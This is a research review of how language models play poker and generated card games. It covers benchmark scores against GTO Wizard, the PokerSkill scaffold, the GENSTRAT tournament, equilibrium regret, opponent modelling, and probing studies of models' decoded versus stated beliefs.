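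Predictable betting is a more strategic fault. When the program opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with the very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent would soon learn to fold to GPT-5.3's re-raises unless he held an excellent hand. GTO Wizard's program re-raises with a mixture of hands, so its re-raises reveal less about its cards. The models generally seemed to choose a play for the two cards they held without considering which other hands they would play the same way. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are probably highly exploitable. They infer this from charts of the models' opening play, because no opponent in the study tried to exploit it.

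### Two kinds of mistake

The scores can't show whether the models are exploitable. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would never take in that situation and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that an equilibrium player would sometimes take, but that the agent takes too often or too rarely.

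A bluff on the last round shows why the benchmark detects only mistakes that lower the agent's expected winnings. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, and the agent has a worthless hand that will lose if the cards are shown. It can give up and win nothing, or bet 10 as a bluff. In the simplest version, an equilibrium opponent calls half the time, so the bluff is equally likely to win 10 or lose 10 and also earns nothing on average. The agent's average score against this opponent is therefore the same whether it bluffs with every worthless hand or with none.

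An equilibrium player mixes two actions only when both earn the same against the equilibrium opponent. If one earned more, the player would always choose it. So as long as the opponent doesn't change its strategy, mixing the actions in the wrong proportions doesn't reduce the agent's expected winnings.

An opponent who adapts can exploit an agent that bluffs too rarely or too often. If the agent never bluffs, the opponent can fold every time it bets, so its winning hands earn only the 10 already in the pot. Against a player who calls half the time, those hands would have averaged 15. If the agent bluffs too often, the opponent can call every time. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adjust to its opponent, so it does neither. It is like the uniform player in rock-paper-scissors, who only breaks even against "always rock".

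So the leading models' losses of 16 to 20 bb/100 come from expected-value mistakes, apart from the remaining luck and any imperfection in the program. GPT-5.3 may have lost very little in this test by re-raising predictably, and the benchmark could not have penalized it for predictability alone. Provost and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the benchmark with opponent modelling.

Tests with an answer key have a similar limitation. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models choose the right action in 11,000 poker situations. GPT-4 scored highest among the models tested without further training, with 54% correct. To give each question one clear answer, the test includes only situations in which the solver's solution chooses one action more than half the time. A model that always took the solver's most common action in each situation would get full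 marks, even though its play would be completely predictable.

### PokerSkill and the program around the model

The benchmark gave each model little more than a description of the hand. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) put a much larger program around the model and tested it against the same opponent. The program has three main parts.

The first is a context engine, ordinary code that reads the cards and the betting history and describes the situation in standard terms. It might report that the agent has a "strong draw", that the shared cards have three different suits, and that the agent was the last to raise. The model no longer has to work these things out, so it has fewer chances to misread its hand.

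The second part is a library of advice written by poker experts among the authors. It covers 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting patterns, and includes tables for play before the first shared cards appear. The engine selects the passages that fit the situation and puts only those in the prompt.

The third part restricts the model's choices. Each hand starts with a budget for attack (betting) and another for defence (calling), and every bet uses some of it up:

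$$B_{\text{remaining}} = B(h, c) - \sum_{t} w(a_t)$$

*B*(*h*, *c*) is the starting budget for hand *h* in context *c*, and *w*(*a*ₜ) is the amount each bet so far subtracts from it. Bets that are larger relative to the pot subtract more, and a bet of three quarters of the pot subtracts 1.0. A player who pairs the highest card on the board and holds the best possible second card starts with an attack budget of 3 in an ordinary pot, enough for three such bets. A pair of the second-highest card has a budget of at most 1.8, so little remains after one bet. The code uses the remaining budget and the rest of the situation to generate a short list of reasonable actions, and the model chooses one.

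The table gives the results in bb/100, with one standard error. Li and colleagues took the score for the bare Claude Opus 4.6 from the original benchmark and measured the others themselves, over at least 5,000 hands each.

| Agent | Without PokerSkill | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
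| Rules with no model | n/a | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

GPT-5.5's loss fell by 57%. Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 12.4 bb/100, which is more than the gap between that model and the best one in the original benchmark. Reports of a model's poker score should therefore also describe the program surrounding it. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are each a little over twice their standard error, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 could be chance. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, since a table in its appendix gives PokerSkill's score as −6.1 ± 6.6.

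### Whether the model or the frame earned the gain

In the last row of the table, code always took the first action on the list, without a language model, and lost 13.2 bb/100, exactly as much as GPT-5.5 lost on its own. Combined, they lost 5.7 bb/100. The simplest explanation is that each contributed something the other lacked.

The evidence that a model adds anything to the rules comes mostly from GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 with PokerSkill did 5.2 bb/100 better than the rules alone, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. The advantage of Claude Opus 4.7 was smaller and much less certain.

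Taking the first action on the list is also a crude way to follow the rules, because the list is not ranked from best to worst. A program that chose at random from the list, or followed a slightly better rule, might have recovered some of the gain without any model. A small, cheap language model in the same setup would also have been a useful comparison. The context engine also prevents misreading, so a third version could have given GPT-5.5 only the correct description of its hand, to separate the value of accurate reading from that of expert advice. Li and colleagues report none of these versions and acknowledge that they did not isolate how much the model contributed.

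It also isn't clear how often the model had a real decision to make. In one hand whose prompts appear in the paper, GPT-5.5 gave "GTO range table" as its only reason for raising before the first shared cards. In the next round, the only option listed was a bet of a quarter of the pot, and the instructions described the attack budget as binding, so GPT-5.5 had little choice but to bet 5 into a pot of 18.

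PokerSkill plays without consulting a solver or retraining the model, and in that sense it is "training-free and solver-free", as Li and colleagues call it. But the experts who wrote its library had studied solver solutions for years, and the library's opening tables are meant to reproduce equilibrium frequencies. The system shows that a model can make good use of expert knowledge that someone has organized for it. It provides little evidence that the model could find a strategy for an unfamiliar game without such a library.

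The library also contains an error that GTO Wizard would hardly punish. Its general advice is that a player who bets the size of the pot on the last round should have two strong hands for every bluff, so a third of the bets should be bluffs. This is correct, because the caller risks one pot to win two and would profit from calling every time if the share were any higher. The supplementary notes for the same round give a different formula for the share of bluffs, the bet divided by the pot plus the bet. Read literally, this would make half of pot-sized bets bluffs. Bluffing too often is a frequency mistake, so a model that followed the formula could still score well against GTO Wizard but lose heavily to an opponent who always called.

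### The comparison with Slumbot

Slumbot, the older champion, lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard's program, and all three models lost less than that with PokerSkill. Li and colleagues present this as outperforming Slumbot, though they note that the comparison is indirect. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.5 also lost less than Slumbot without any help, and so did the rules with no model, which Li and colleagues say are not a strong strategy by themselves.

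PokerSkill and Slumbot did not play each other in these tests, and results against a common opponent don't show which would win head to head. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who plays paper nine times in ten and forfeits the tenth round loses on average to an opponent who picks each move with equal odds, while a player who always plays rock breaks even. Yet the player who forfeits would beat the one who always plays rock in nine rounds out of ten. Slumbot could likewise lose more than PokerSkill to an equilibrium opponent and still be harder to exploit, or better at beating PokerSkill. Some of Slumbot's losses may also be specific to this opponent, because Slumbot uses a strategy computed in advance for a limited set of bet sizes and GTO Wizard's program can bet other amounts.

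The conditions also differed. Slumbot's match took place in 2022 and the PokerSkill tests in 2026, and the company has said it keeps improving its program. A fair comparison would need a direct match between the two and preferably results against several other opponents.

The ranking of poker agents can change with the opponent. In a student thesis, Yuanheng Li (2026) built an agent that combines a cautious strategy with one that exploits opponents' habits. The agent did not beat Slumbot, but a variant of it won substantially more than Slumbot did against opponents who were clearly far from equilibrium.

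### Later models

Published scores against GTO Wizard's program seem to stop at GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform designed to keep adding new models, where language models play one another at ten games, including two-player no-limit hold'em. The ratings rank the models but don't measure how far their play is from equilibrium. A model can gain rating points by making fewer expected-value mistakes or by winning more from weak opponents, but only making fewer mistakes would raise its score against GTO Wizard's program.

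## Card games generated fresh for each test

Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT to test AI agents on unfamiliar games. It generates a new card game for each number an experimenter enters, and the experimenter can generate harder games when the current ones become too easy.

Familiarity with a game can make a large difference to how well a model plays, at least for a small model. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on zero-sum games presented only as payoff tables. The model did perfectly on textbook games. With four tries at each random table, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of the two-by-two games, 18% of the three-by-three games and 2% of the five-by-five games. Choosing every action equally often would have come close in 18%, 4% and 4%, respectively.

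Testing programs on generated games predates language models by decades. Pell's *METAGAME* proposed a contest in which programs receive the rules of new games from a public generator and play them against one another. His generator in *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* drew features such as board size and piece movement from probability distributions.

A language model can also invent the games. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 games, but only 126 passed their filters. Many of the others crashed, never ended or showed no sign that a player could reliably win. The rules also may not match the code, and the researchers checked this by hand in only ten games. GENSTRAT avoids some of these problems by assembling its games from ready-made modules for dealing, peeking, betting and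 so on, each with its own rule text.

### From a number to a game

A seed number fixes every random choice the generator makes, so the same seed and settings always give the same game. A complexity setting controls how often unusual features appear. At low complexity, the games resemble Kuhn poker. The generator joins the rule texts of the chosen modules into a rulebook, which the model receives as its prompt.

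Seed 4643 produces a game for two players, Alice and Bob. The deck has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and of hearts. Each player starts with 10 chips, puts 3 in the pot and receives three cards. Some hands give the player a secret role. For example, if all of Alice's cards are clubs, she becomes the "Sentinel" and sees one of Bob's cards.

In the first betting round, one player can bet any number of chips, and the other must call or fold. If both still have more than 3 chips, each draws a card and they bet again, 1 chip at a time. Further stages may follow in which they swap cards or secretly choose "Press", "Hold" or "Bluff". If nobody has folded, the hand with more points wins the pot.

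Poker habits don't help much with the scoring. Tens count 10, jacks 11, queens 12 and kings 13, but each king carries a 3-point penalty and a pair of jacks earns a 3-point bonus. A king is therefore worth the same as a ten, and the best three-card hand is two jacks and a queen, with 37 points.

The size of the first bet can change the rest of the game. Suppose Alice bets 3 chips and Bob calls. Both have 4 left, so they play a second round and draw the last two cards in the deck. If she bets 4 instead and he calls, both have 3 left, so the betting ends and the two cards stay in the deck. When either player holds a pair, which happens in 60% of deals, the players then choose among Press, Hold and Bluff, and some combinations of choices let one of them draw a card. Even the worst four-card hand is worth 40 points, so whoever draws is certain to win the pot. After a bet of 3, the same combinations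 give nobody a card because the deck is empty. A player who looks only at the current hand would miss this difference.

Combining features at random often produces a bad game, so the generator plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves. It rejects the game if players average more than ten moves each, if one seat wins more than 65% of the decided games, or if too many stages or conditions hardly ever matter. It also rejects any game with a branch that can never occur. Of 12,351 seeds, 2,000 passed, or about one in six. Games that pass can still contain some clutter. In seed 4643, one stage takes place only if the pot holds more than 3 chips, but the opening payments have already put 6 in it.

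A rulebook can still differ from the program that runs the game. Checks after the tournament showed that 34 of its 50 rulebooks left out or misstated a detail, such as when a player pays a hidden cost. They also revealed one program error, which affected about 1% of matches. Both players had the same faulty text, and when the researchers replayed the four games most likely to be affected, no model moved by more than one rank.

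### Five measures of difficulty

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game by five measures, or complexity axes. They compute these measures by having simple programs play the game, without using any language model.

| Axis | What it measures | Percentile of seed 4643 |
|---|---|---|
| State space | How many different situations players can meet | 82nd |
| Temporal contingency | How much the comparison between actions depends on hidden cards and later play | 88th |
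| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing a neighbour of the best action, such as the next bet size | 48th |
| Information | How much a player loses by ignoring its own cards | 46th |
| Opponent dependence | How much the comparison between actions depends on the opponent's strategy | 44th |

Temporal contingency matters most for the results. At each decision, the program estimates what every action would earn in many possible futures, which differ in the hidden cards, the opponent and the later moves. It then splits the variance of these earnings into three parts:

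$$V_{\text{total}} = V_{a} + V_{c} + V_{a \times c}$$

*V*ₐ is the part of the total that comes from some actions being better on average. *V*<sub>c</sub> is the part that comes from some futures being luckier whatever the player does. *V*<sub>a×c</sub> is the part that comes from how the gap between actions changes with the future. The score is *V*<sub>a×c</sub> as a share of the total, averaged over decisions.

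Suppose a bet gains 4 chips in one future and loses 4 in another, while checking earns nothing in either. Neither action is better on average, so *V*ₐ is 0. The other two parts are 4 each, and the score is one half. If the bet gained 4 in both futures, the score would be zero.

Despite its name, this axis doesn't isolate planning. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a game of guessing a hidden coin flip for a stake would get the maximum score of 1, even though it ends after one move.

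Similarly, opponent dependence doesn't measure how much a player would gain by adapting to a known opponent. The researchers calculated that gain separately and found almost none in any game. But they used strategies with randomly drawn probabilities, which may have fewer exploitable patterns than real players' strategies.

### The tournament

Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50 widely differing games from the 2,000 accepted. Nine models played over 36,000 matches in April and May 2026, and the researchers added three more models in September, bringing the total above 40,000 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the researchers prompted the model to win as many chips as it could on average.

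To reduce the effect of luck, two models played each deal twice, swapping seats so each held the good cards once. If both models play every hand the same way, the two results cancel exactly. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes the same method in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The method is simpler than AIVAT and needs no estimate of what each hand is worth, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that each pair of hands counts as only one measurement.

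The method suits betting games particularly well. *Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) estimated how it changes the full width of the 95% interval for a win rate measured over 1,000 games. The width fell from 6.2 to 3.5 percentage points in poker, but by no more than 0.6 points in any of ten other tabletop games.

Each model has a strength α, and the researchers choose the strengths that best fit the chip margins:

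$$y = \alpha_i - \alpha_j + \varepsilon$$

Here *y* is the margin by which model *i* beats model *j*, and ε is the remaining luck. The strengths add up to zero, so a model with a strength of +0.5 wins half a chip more per game than the average entrant would against the same opponent. Llama 3.3 lost so heavily that it stretches the whole scale, so the table also includes a fit without it. Brackets show 95% intervals.

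| Model | All 50 games | All 50, without Llama | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | +0.72 | +0.50 [0.30, 0.70] | +1.52 [0.95, 2.09] |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.41 [0.32, 0.50] | +1.22 [0.88, 1.57] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | +0.63 | +0.40 [0.20, 0.61] | +0.74 [−0.23, 1.55] |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.35 [0.28, 0.43] | +1.28 [0.96, 1.59] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.18 [0.07, 0.29] | +0.72 [0.28, 1.20] |
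| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | +0.45 | +0.20 [0.00, 0.39] | +1.10 [0.58, 1.64] |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.15 | −0.06 [−0.14, 0.01] | +0.11 [−0.23, 0.45] |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.17 [−0.25, −0.09] | −0.26 [−0.61, 0.07] |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.35 [−0.44, −0.27] | −0.10 [−0.41, 0.24] |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.66 [−0.74, −0.58] | −1.07 [−1.41, −0.74] |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.79 [−0.88, −0.70] | −1.22 [−1.62, −0.83] |
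| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | n/a | −4.05 [−4.46, −3.61] |

The order of the top four is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The September models have the widest intervals because each met only three to five opponents. The ranking also depends on counting chips. A Bradley-Terry fit, which uses only who won, gives a somewhat different order (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order) because some models win often but by small amounts.

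The models differ more in strength on the hardest games. The gap between the best and worst models is 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight hardest. Llama accounts for much of both gaps, but the gap among the other eleven models also grows, from 1.3 chips to 2.7.

Part of the wider spread on the hardest games comes from how the researchers defined "hardest", because they weighted the five axes to match where models differed most. When they learned the weights on half of the games and tested them on the other half, the spread on the hardest games was still 5.2 chips. Ranking games by temporal contingency alone, which uses no match results, gives spreads of 1.8, 3.0 and 5.0 chips for the lowest, middle and highest thirds. Larger stakes also explain part of the wider spread. After the researchers scaled each game by how much its payoffs vary under random play, the spread on the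 hardest games fell from 1.7 to 1.35 times the overall spread. Their most cautious scaling reduced it to 1.12 times.

Weak models do worse than strong ones mostly because they make basic errors. More than half of what the three weakest models lost to the top six came from deals in which they held weak hands, and the error that lost them the most was calling bets with those hands. Difficulty reading the rulebooks, which run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, also contributes. Llama's extra losses in games with many situations shrink by more than half once the analysis controls for rulebook length.

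A model's average strength can also hide uneven play. The earlier version by Shadarevian and colleagues reported that two of the top three models were noticeably more erratic than the third across similar games. The November revision no longer supports such fine distinctions, because the April frontier models' unevenness scores range from 0.08 to 0.12 and the researchers say they can't resolve differences below about 0.1.

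### Play against exact equilibria

To find out how well the best models play, Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games, 26 exactly and one with negligible error. They then had ten of the models play against the equilibrium strategy.

The five frontier models together roughly broke even, losing 0.004 chips per deal, with an interval from a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. The 1,080 matches amount to only four per model and game, too few to separate the frontier models from one another.

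The regret of a single decision is the number of chips it gives up compared with the best available action when the rest of the deal follows the equilibrium. Over 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 solved games, GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99% of the time. The frontier models as a group chose zero-regret actions 98% of the time on the easiest third of the 50 games and 93% on the hardest third. For the weakest, the rate fell from 89% to 69%.

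The figures for the hardest third come from only two games, because most of the others were too large to solve. The researchers therefore have the least evidence about equilibrium play where the models differ most. It is also risky to extend the result to larger games, because GPT-5.4 was in the frontier group that broke even here but lost heavily at full-sized poker in GTO Wizard's benchmark.

A player with zero regret makes no expected-value mistakes but can still be predictable. To test whether the models randomized, the researchers used situations where the equilibrium mixes actions and gave each model the same prompt ten times for each situation. The strongest models nearly always chose the action that the equilibrium uses more often. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of the situations. GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium mixture and may have matched it exactly.

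The models appear to lose little from this predictability. A best-responding opponent would gain about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra's choices in these situations, 0.06 from the top models' on average and 0.13 from the weakest models'. But these figures cover only the loss from failing to randomize, because they assume that the model plays the equilibrium everywhere else. A real opponent could also profit from the model's other mistakes and steer the game towards situations where they add up. The calculation also covers only solved games, and randomizing may be worth more in larger ones.

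### Opponents with known and unknown strategies

Knowing the equilibrium can hurt a player who misjudges the opponent. In the game from seed 4968, the deck has a jack, a queen and a king, and everyone learns who holds the queen, so the other player must have the jack or the king. In equilibrium, that player bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in thirteen. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, which calls with the queen every time, so it lost six chips on each bluff. GPT-5.4 also worked out the equilibrium but folded the queen when facing a bet, which happened to be right because the other models almost never bluffed.

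Astra played a single deal with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not discover that Llama always calls. To test how much such knowledge helps, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies for 20 games as programs. Five models then played against these programs with a full description of the opponent's strategy in their prompt. Three of the five also played the same deals without the description.

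The description improved results by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.30. Of the three models, only GPT-5.4 showed a significant gain when analyzed individually. For five solved games, the researchers could also score each model from 0 (the worst possible response to the program) to 1 (the best).

| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
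| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error. The two frontier models could work out an almost perfect response to a strategy they had read, which is a real strategic ability. Llama did no better with the description than without it. The frontier models scored lower against hidden strategies, but they had seen nothing of the opponent before the deal began, so even a perfect player would have had to guess. Their lower scores therefore don't show that they are poor at opponent modelling.

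The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. A language model scored 9,778 passages of reasoning for how much they dealt with the opponent, the player's own cards and future moves. More reasoning about the cards was linked to higher winnings in games where private information matters, and more planning was linked to higher winnings in games high in temporal contingency. There was no such link for reasoning about the opponent. These links may not be causal, since a model may write more about its cards when they happen to decide the deal.

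### New games and general ability

To test whether the ranking held beyond these 50 games, Shadarevian and colleagues drew ten new games from the generator and recorded their predictions before any model played. Across 440 matches, the models finished in nearly the predicted order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. On ten generated card games without betting, the agreement with the original ranking was 0.83.

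They also built six games of other kinds: three card games, a board game with hidden areas, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. Each game alone ranked ten models much as the benchmark had, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.88. Averaging the models' results over all six games raised the correlation to 0.95. Individual models still did better in some games than others. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the card games.

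These correlations might only reflect that some models are better at everything. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the differences in their scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) put the figure at 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. That share seems to fall as models specialize, though the most recent group in Krakauer's paper has only four models. With a common factor this strong, almost any two tests will rank models similarly.

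Shadarevian and colleagues therefore controlled for LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between two models' answers. A partial correlation estimates how far two rankings agree beyond what a third would lead one to expect. Let *B* be the benchmark, *N* the new games and *A* LMArena:

$$r_{BN \cdot A} = \frac{r_{BN} - r_{BA}\, r_{NA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{BA}^{2})(1 - r_{NA}^{2})}}$$

Results on the benchmark and the new games have a correlation of 0.95. LMArena scores have a correlation of 0.75 with the benchmark and 0.72 with the new games. After controlling for LMArena scores, the correlation between the benchmark and the new games is about 0.89 based on these rounded figures, and the researchers report 0.90. It would be close to zero if the two sets of games shared only the general ability that LMArena measures.

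This is the best evidence so far that strategic skill is partly separate from general ability, but with only ten models the estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena is also an imperfect control, because people's votes partly reflect style and helpfulness in conversation. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on the benchmark but fifth on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first on LMArena but sixth on the benchmark. Part of the skill the games share may be arithmetic or following long rules, which LMArena could easily miss. A control based on mathematics and logic tests would be stricter.

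All the games have two players, and only the market and the negotiation are general-sum. Even there, the ranking used the difference between the players' payoffs, so a model could improve its ranking by reducing the other player's payoff. The negotiation results also include what each side earned. Models that ranked higher on the benchmark generally earned more for themselves (a correlation of 0.82), but the total value of their deals was less closely correlated with the ranking (0.54). The weaker models made nearly all the deals in which a player accepted less than it would have had by walking away.

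## What models know about an opponent and fail to use

A player can lose by misjudging its opponent, or by judging the opponent correctly and then choosing the wrong action. Winnings don't show which happened, just as the poker scores didn't show how much of a model's loss came from misread cards. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu tried to separate the two causes by looking inside models as they played.

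The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. All three have open weights, so researchers can record their internal activity, which companies don't expose for their leading models. The researchers prompted the models for only an action, with no written reasoning.

| Game | How it works | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-action games | Two players choose A or B at the same time, with random payoffs, for up to 30 rounds | The opponent's strategy or type; the equilibrium |
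| Generalized Kuhn poker | Three players each get one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds | An opponent's card |
| The Chameleon | Three players know a secret word and a fourth, the chameleon, doesn't; each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is | The secret word; the chameleon's identity |

Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" to mean a model's estimate of a hidden fact, whether or not the model acts on it.

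### How a probe decodes a belief

A language model processes its prompt in layers. After each layer, its activity at the current word is a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a hidden fact from these numbers.

To decode an opponent's strategy, the researchers first simulated 4,000 two-action games with strategies they had drawn at random, so they knew the right answer for each game. They recorded the hidden state *h* at the moment the model produced the letter of its next action. The probe's estimate is

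$$\hat{q} = \text{softmax}(W h + c)$$

*W* and *c* are weights that give each possible answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers adjusted the weights on 65% of the games to match the estimates to the true strategies as closely as possible. They used another 15% to choose settings, such as which layer to read, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%. None of this changes the model itself.

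To get the model's stated belief, the researchers showed it the same game and asked it directly, for example, how likely the opponent was to play A.

### Decoded beliefs and stated beliefs

The beliefs decoded from the models' hidden states were generally more accurate than the beliefs the models stated. Sobotka and colleagues call this difference the observation-belief gap. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where they trained no probe and instead compared the hidden state with the model's own internal representations of the candidate words. The gap remained when they relabelled the actions or rewrote the games as business decisions.

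The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on thousands of games labelled with the answers, while the model had no such practice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this problem by using only a model's outputs. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, for a medical decision. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model had used, its decision would give no further clue to the true diagnosis. The decisions did give further clues, so the stated probabilities left out some information the models had used, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

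Decoded beliefs became less accurate when the inference took more steps. In one version of the two-action games, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the model had to work out which one it faced.

- With one step, the prompt gave each type's strategy, and the model had to match it to the opponent's past actions. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time.
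- With two steps, each type had different strategies for "blue" and "red" rounds. Accuracy fell below 65%.
- With three steps, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model first had to work out the equilibrium strategies. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, in some cases almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of this decline may come from differences between the games. In the paper's sample prompt for the one-step version, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. After eight rounds, a perfect calculation would pick the right type about 85% of the time. In the three-step sample, the equilibrium frequencies are about 51% and 70%, which are harder to tell apart, so a perfect calculation would be right only about 72% of the time. Two samples aren't enough to tell how much of the average decline this explains, but a fair test would report the best achievable accuracy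 beside the model's.

Beliefs also drifted during repeated play. With the one-step types above, each A from the opponent should multiply the odds in favour of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. By round 10, the correlation between such correct changes and the changes in the decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value. Llama's beliefs still moved in the right direction, but too little. The opponent's first and latest actions were easier to decode than those in the middle. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by hiding its betrayals in the middle of a match, but they did not test it.

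### From a belief to an action

The model's payoffs in one of the paper's sample games show how a belief determines the better action.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

If *q* is the probability that the opponent plays A, the model's average payoffs are

$$u(A) = 3.7q + 9.1(1-q), \qquad u(B) = 8.5q + 4.2(1-q)$$

A and B earn the same on average when *q*, the probability that the opponent plays A, is 4.9/9.7, or about 0.51. B is better when *q* is higher, and A is better when it is lower. If the model believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time, it should expect to earn 5.32 on average from A and 7.21 from B, so it should play B every time. If it chooses at random instead, it earns about 0.95 less per round on average.

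Sobotka and colleagues ran this calculation on the decoded beliefs in 1,000 games. Acting optimally on those beliefs would have earned a better payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. They call this the belief-action gap. Best responses to the stated beliefs also beat the models' own play, so the gap doesn't depend on the probe.

The 95% figure sounds worse than it is because it counts any improvement, however small. A model that chose the better action with 90% probability would still count as falling short. The average payoffs are more informative. Llama's was 34% of the way from random choice to optimal play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

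Some of this loss comes from failing to compare payoffs rather than from ignoring the opponent. In another sample game in the paper, the model gets 4.2 or 4.4 for playing A and 9.6 or 7.9 for playing B, depending on the opponent's action. B is better in both cases, so the model doesn't need to predict what the opponent will do. One action is always better in about half of the games, because the researchers drew every payoff at random.

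The letter labels also affected the choice. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Swapping the order of the options showed that the preference followed the letter A rather than the first position. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' actions considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

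The same pattern appears without an opponent. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) had Gemma 2 27B calculate a score for each option in a gambling task and then choose the one with the highest score. Its calculations were correct 89% of the time, but it often chose the best option it had already tried instead.

### Decodable facts and used facts

A probe can find information that the model never uses. If the hidden state only stores the opponent's past actions from the prompt, a probe can learn to count them even if the model doesn't.

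To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a second linear predictor on the raw game information (the past actions, payoffs and round number, plus the descriptions of the types where relevant) instead of Llama's hidden state. For the equilibrium and the opponent's type, this predictor did no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better. These facts are not simple sums of the raw information, so Llama must have at least partly computed them.

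The payoff comparison, however, depends on the opponent's strategy, which the predictor identified almost as well as the probe did. The 95% result is therefore weak evidence that the models had worked out the opponent's strategy and then ignored it. It does show that they played worse than a simple rule of counting the opponent's actions and choosing the best reply, which is still a serious failure.

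Steering is a more direct test of whether a model uses a belief. The researchers left the prompt unchanged and added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's hidden state, to mimic a different belief about the opponent. They then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved towards those it gives when that belief is true. In the two-action games, the probabilities moved that way in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss at poker, the rate was close to chance.

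This suggests that the decoded beliefs influence actions, but only weakly. But the method may understate their influence, because probe weights can be a poor tool for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared ways of detecting and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all three, the direction in the hidden state that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed it. Steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept.

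Two other studies support this. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. This lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and made them much better at steering. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the hidden state of a model answering true-or-false questions into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%. None of these studies involved games, but repeating the steering experiment with better directions would show whether the weak effect comes from the models or from the method.

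### Models that reason before answering

Sobotka and colleagues could not probe closed models, but their appendix reports what three such models stated and did. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out their reasoning first, but GPT-5.4 mini didn't. The reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every task and had little bias towards particular letters. They identified the opponent's type better with two steps than with one, perhaps because the second pair of strategies provided more evidence. Their beliefs still drifted over repeated play, but more slowly.

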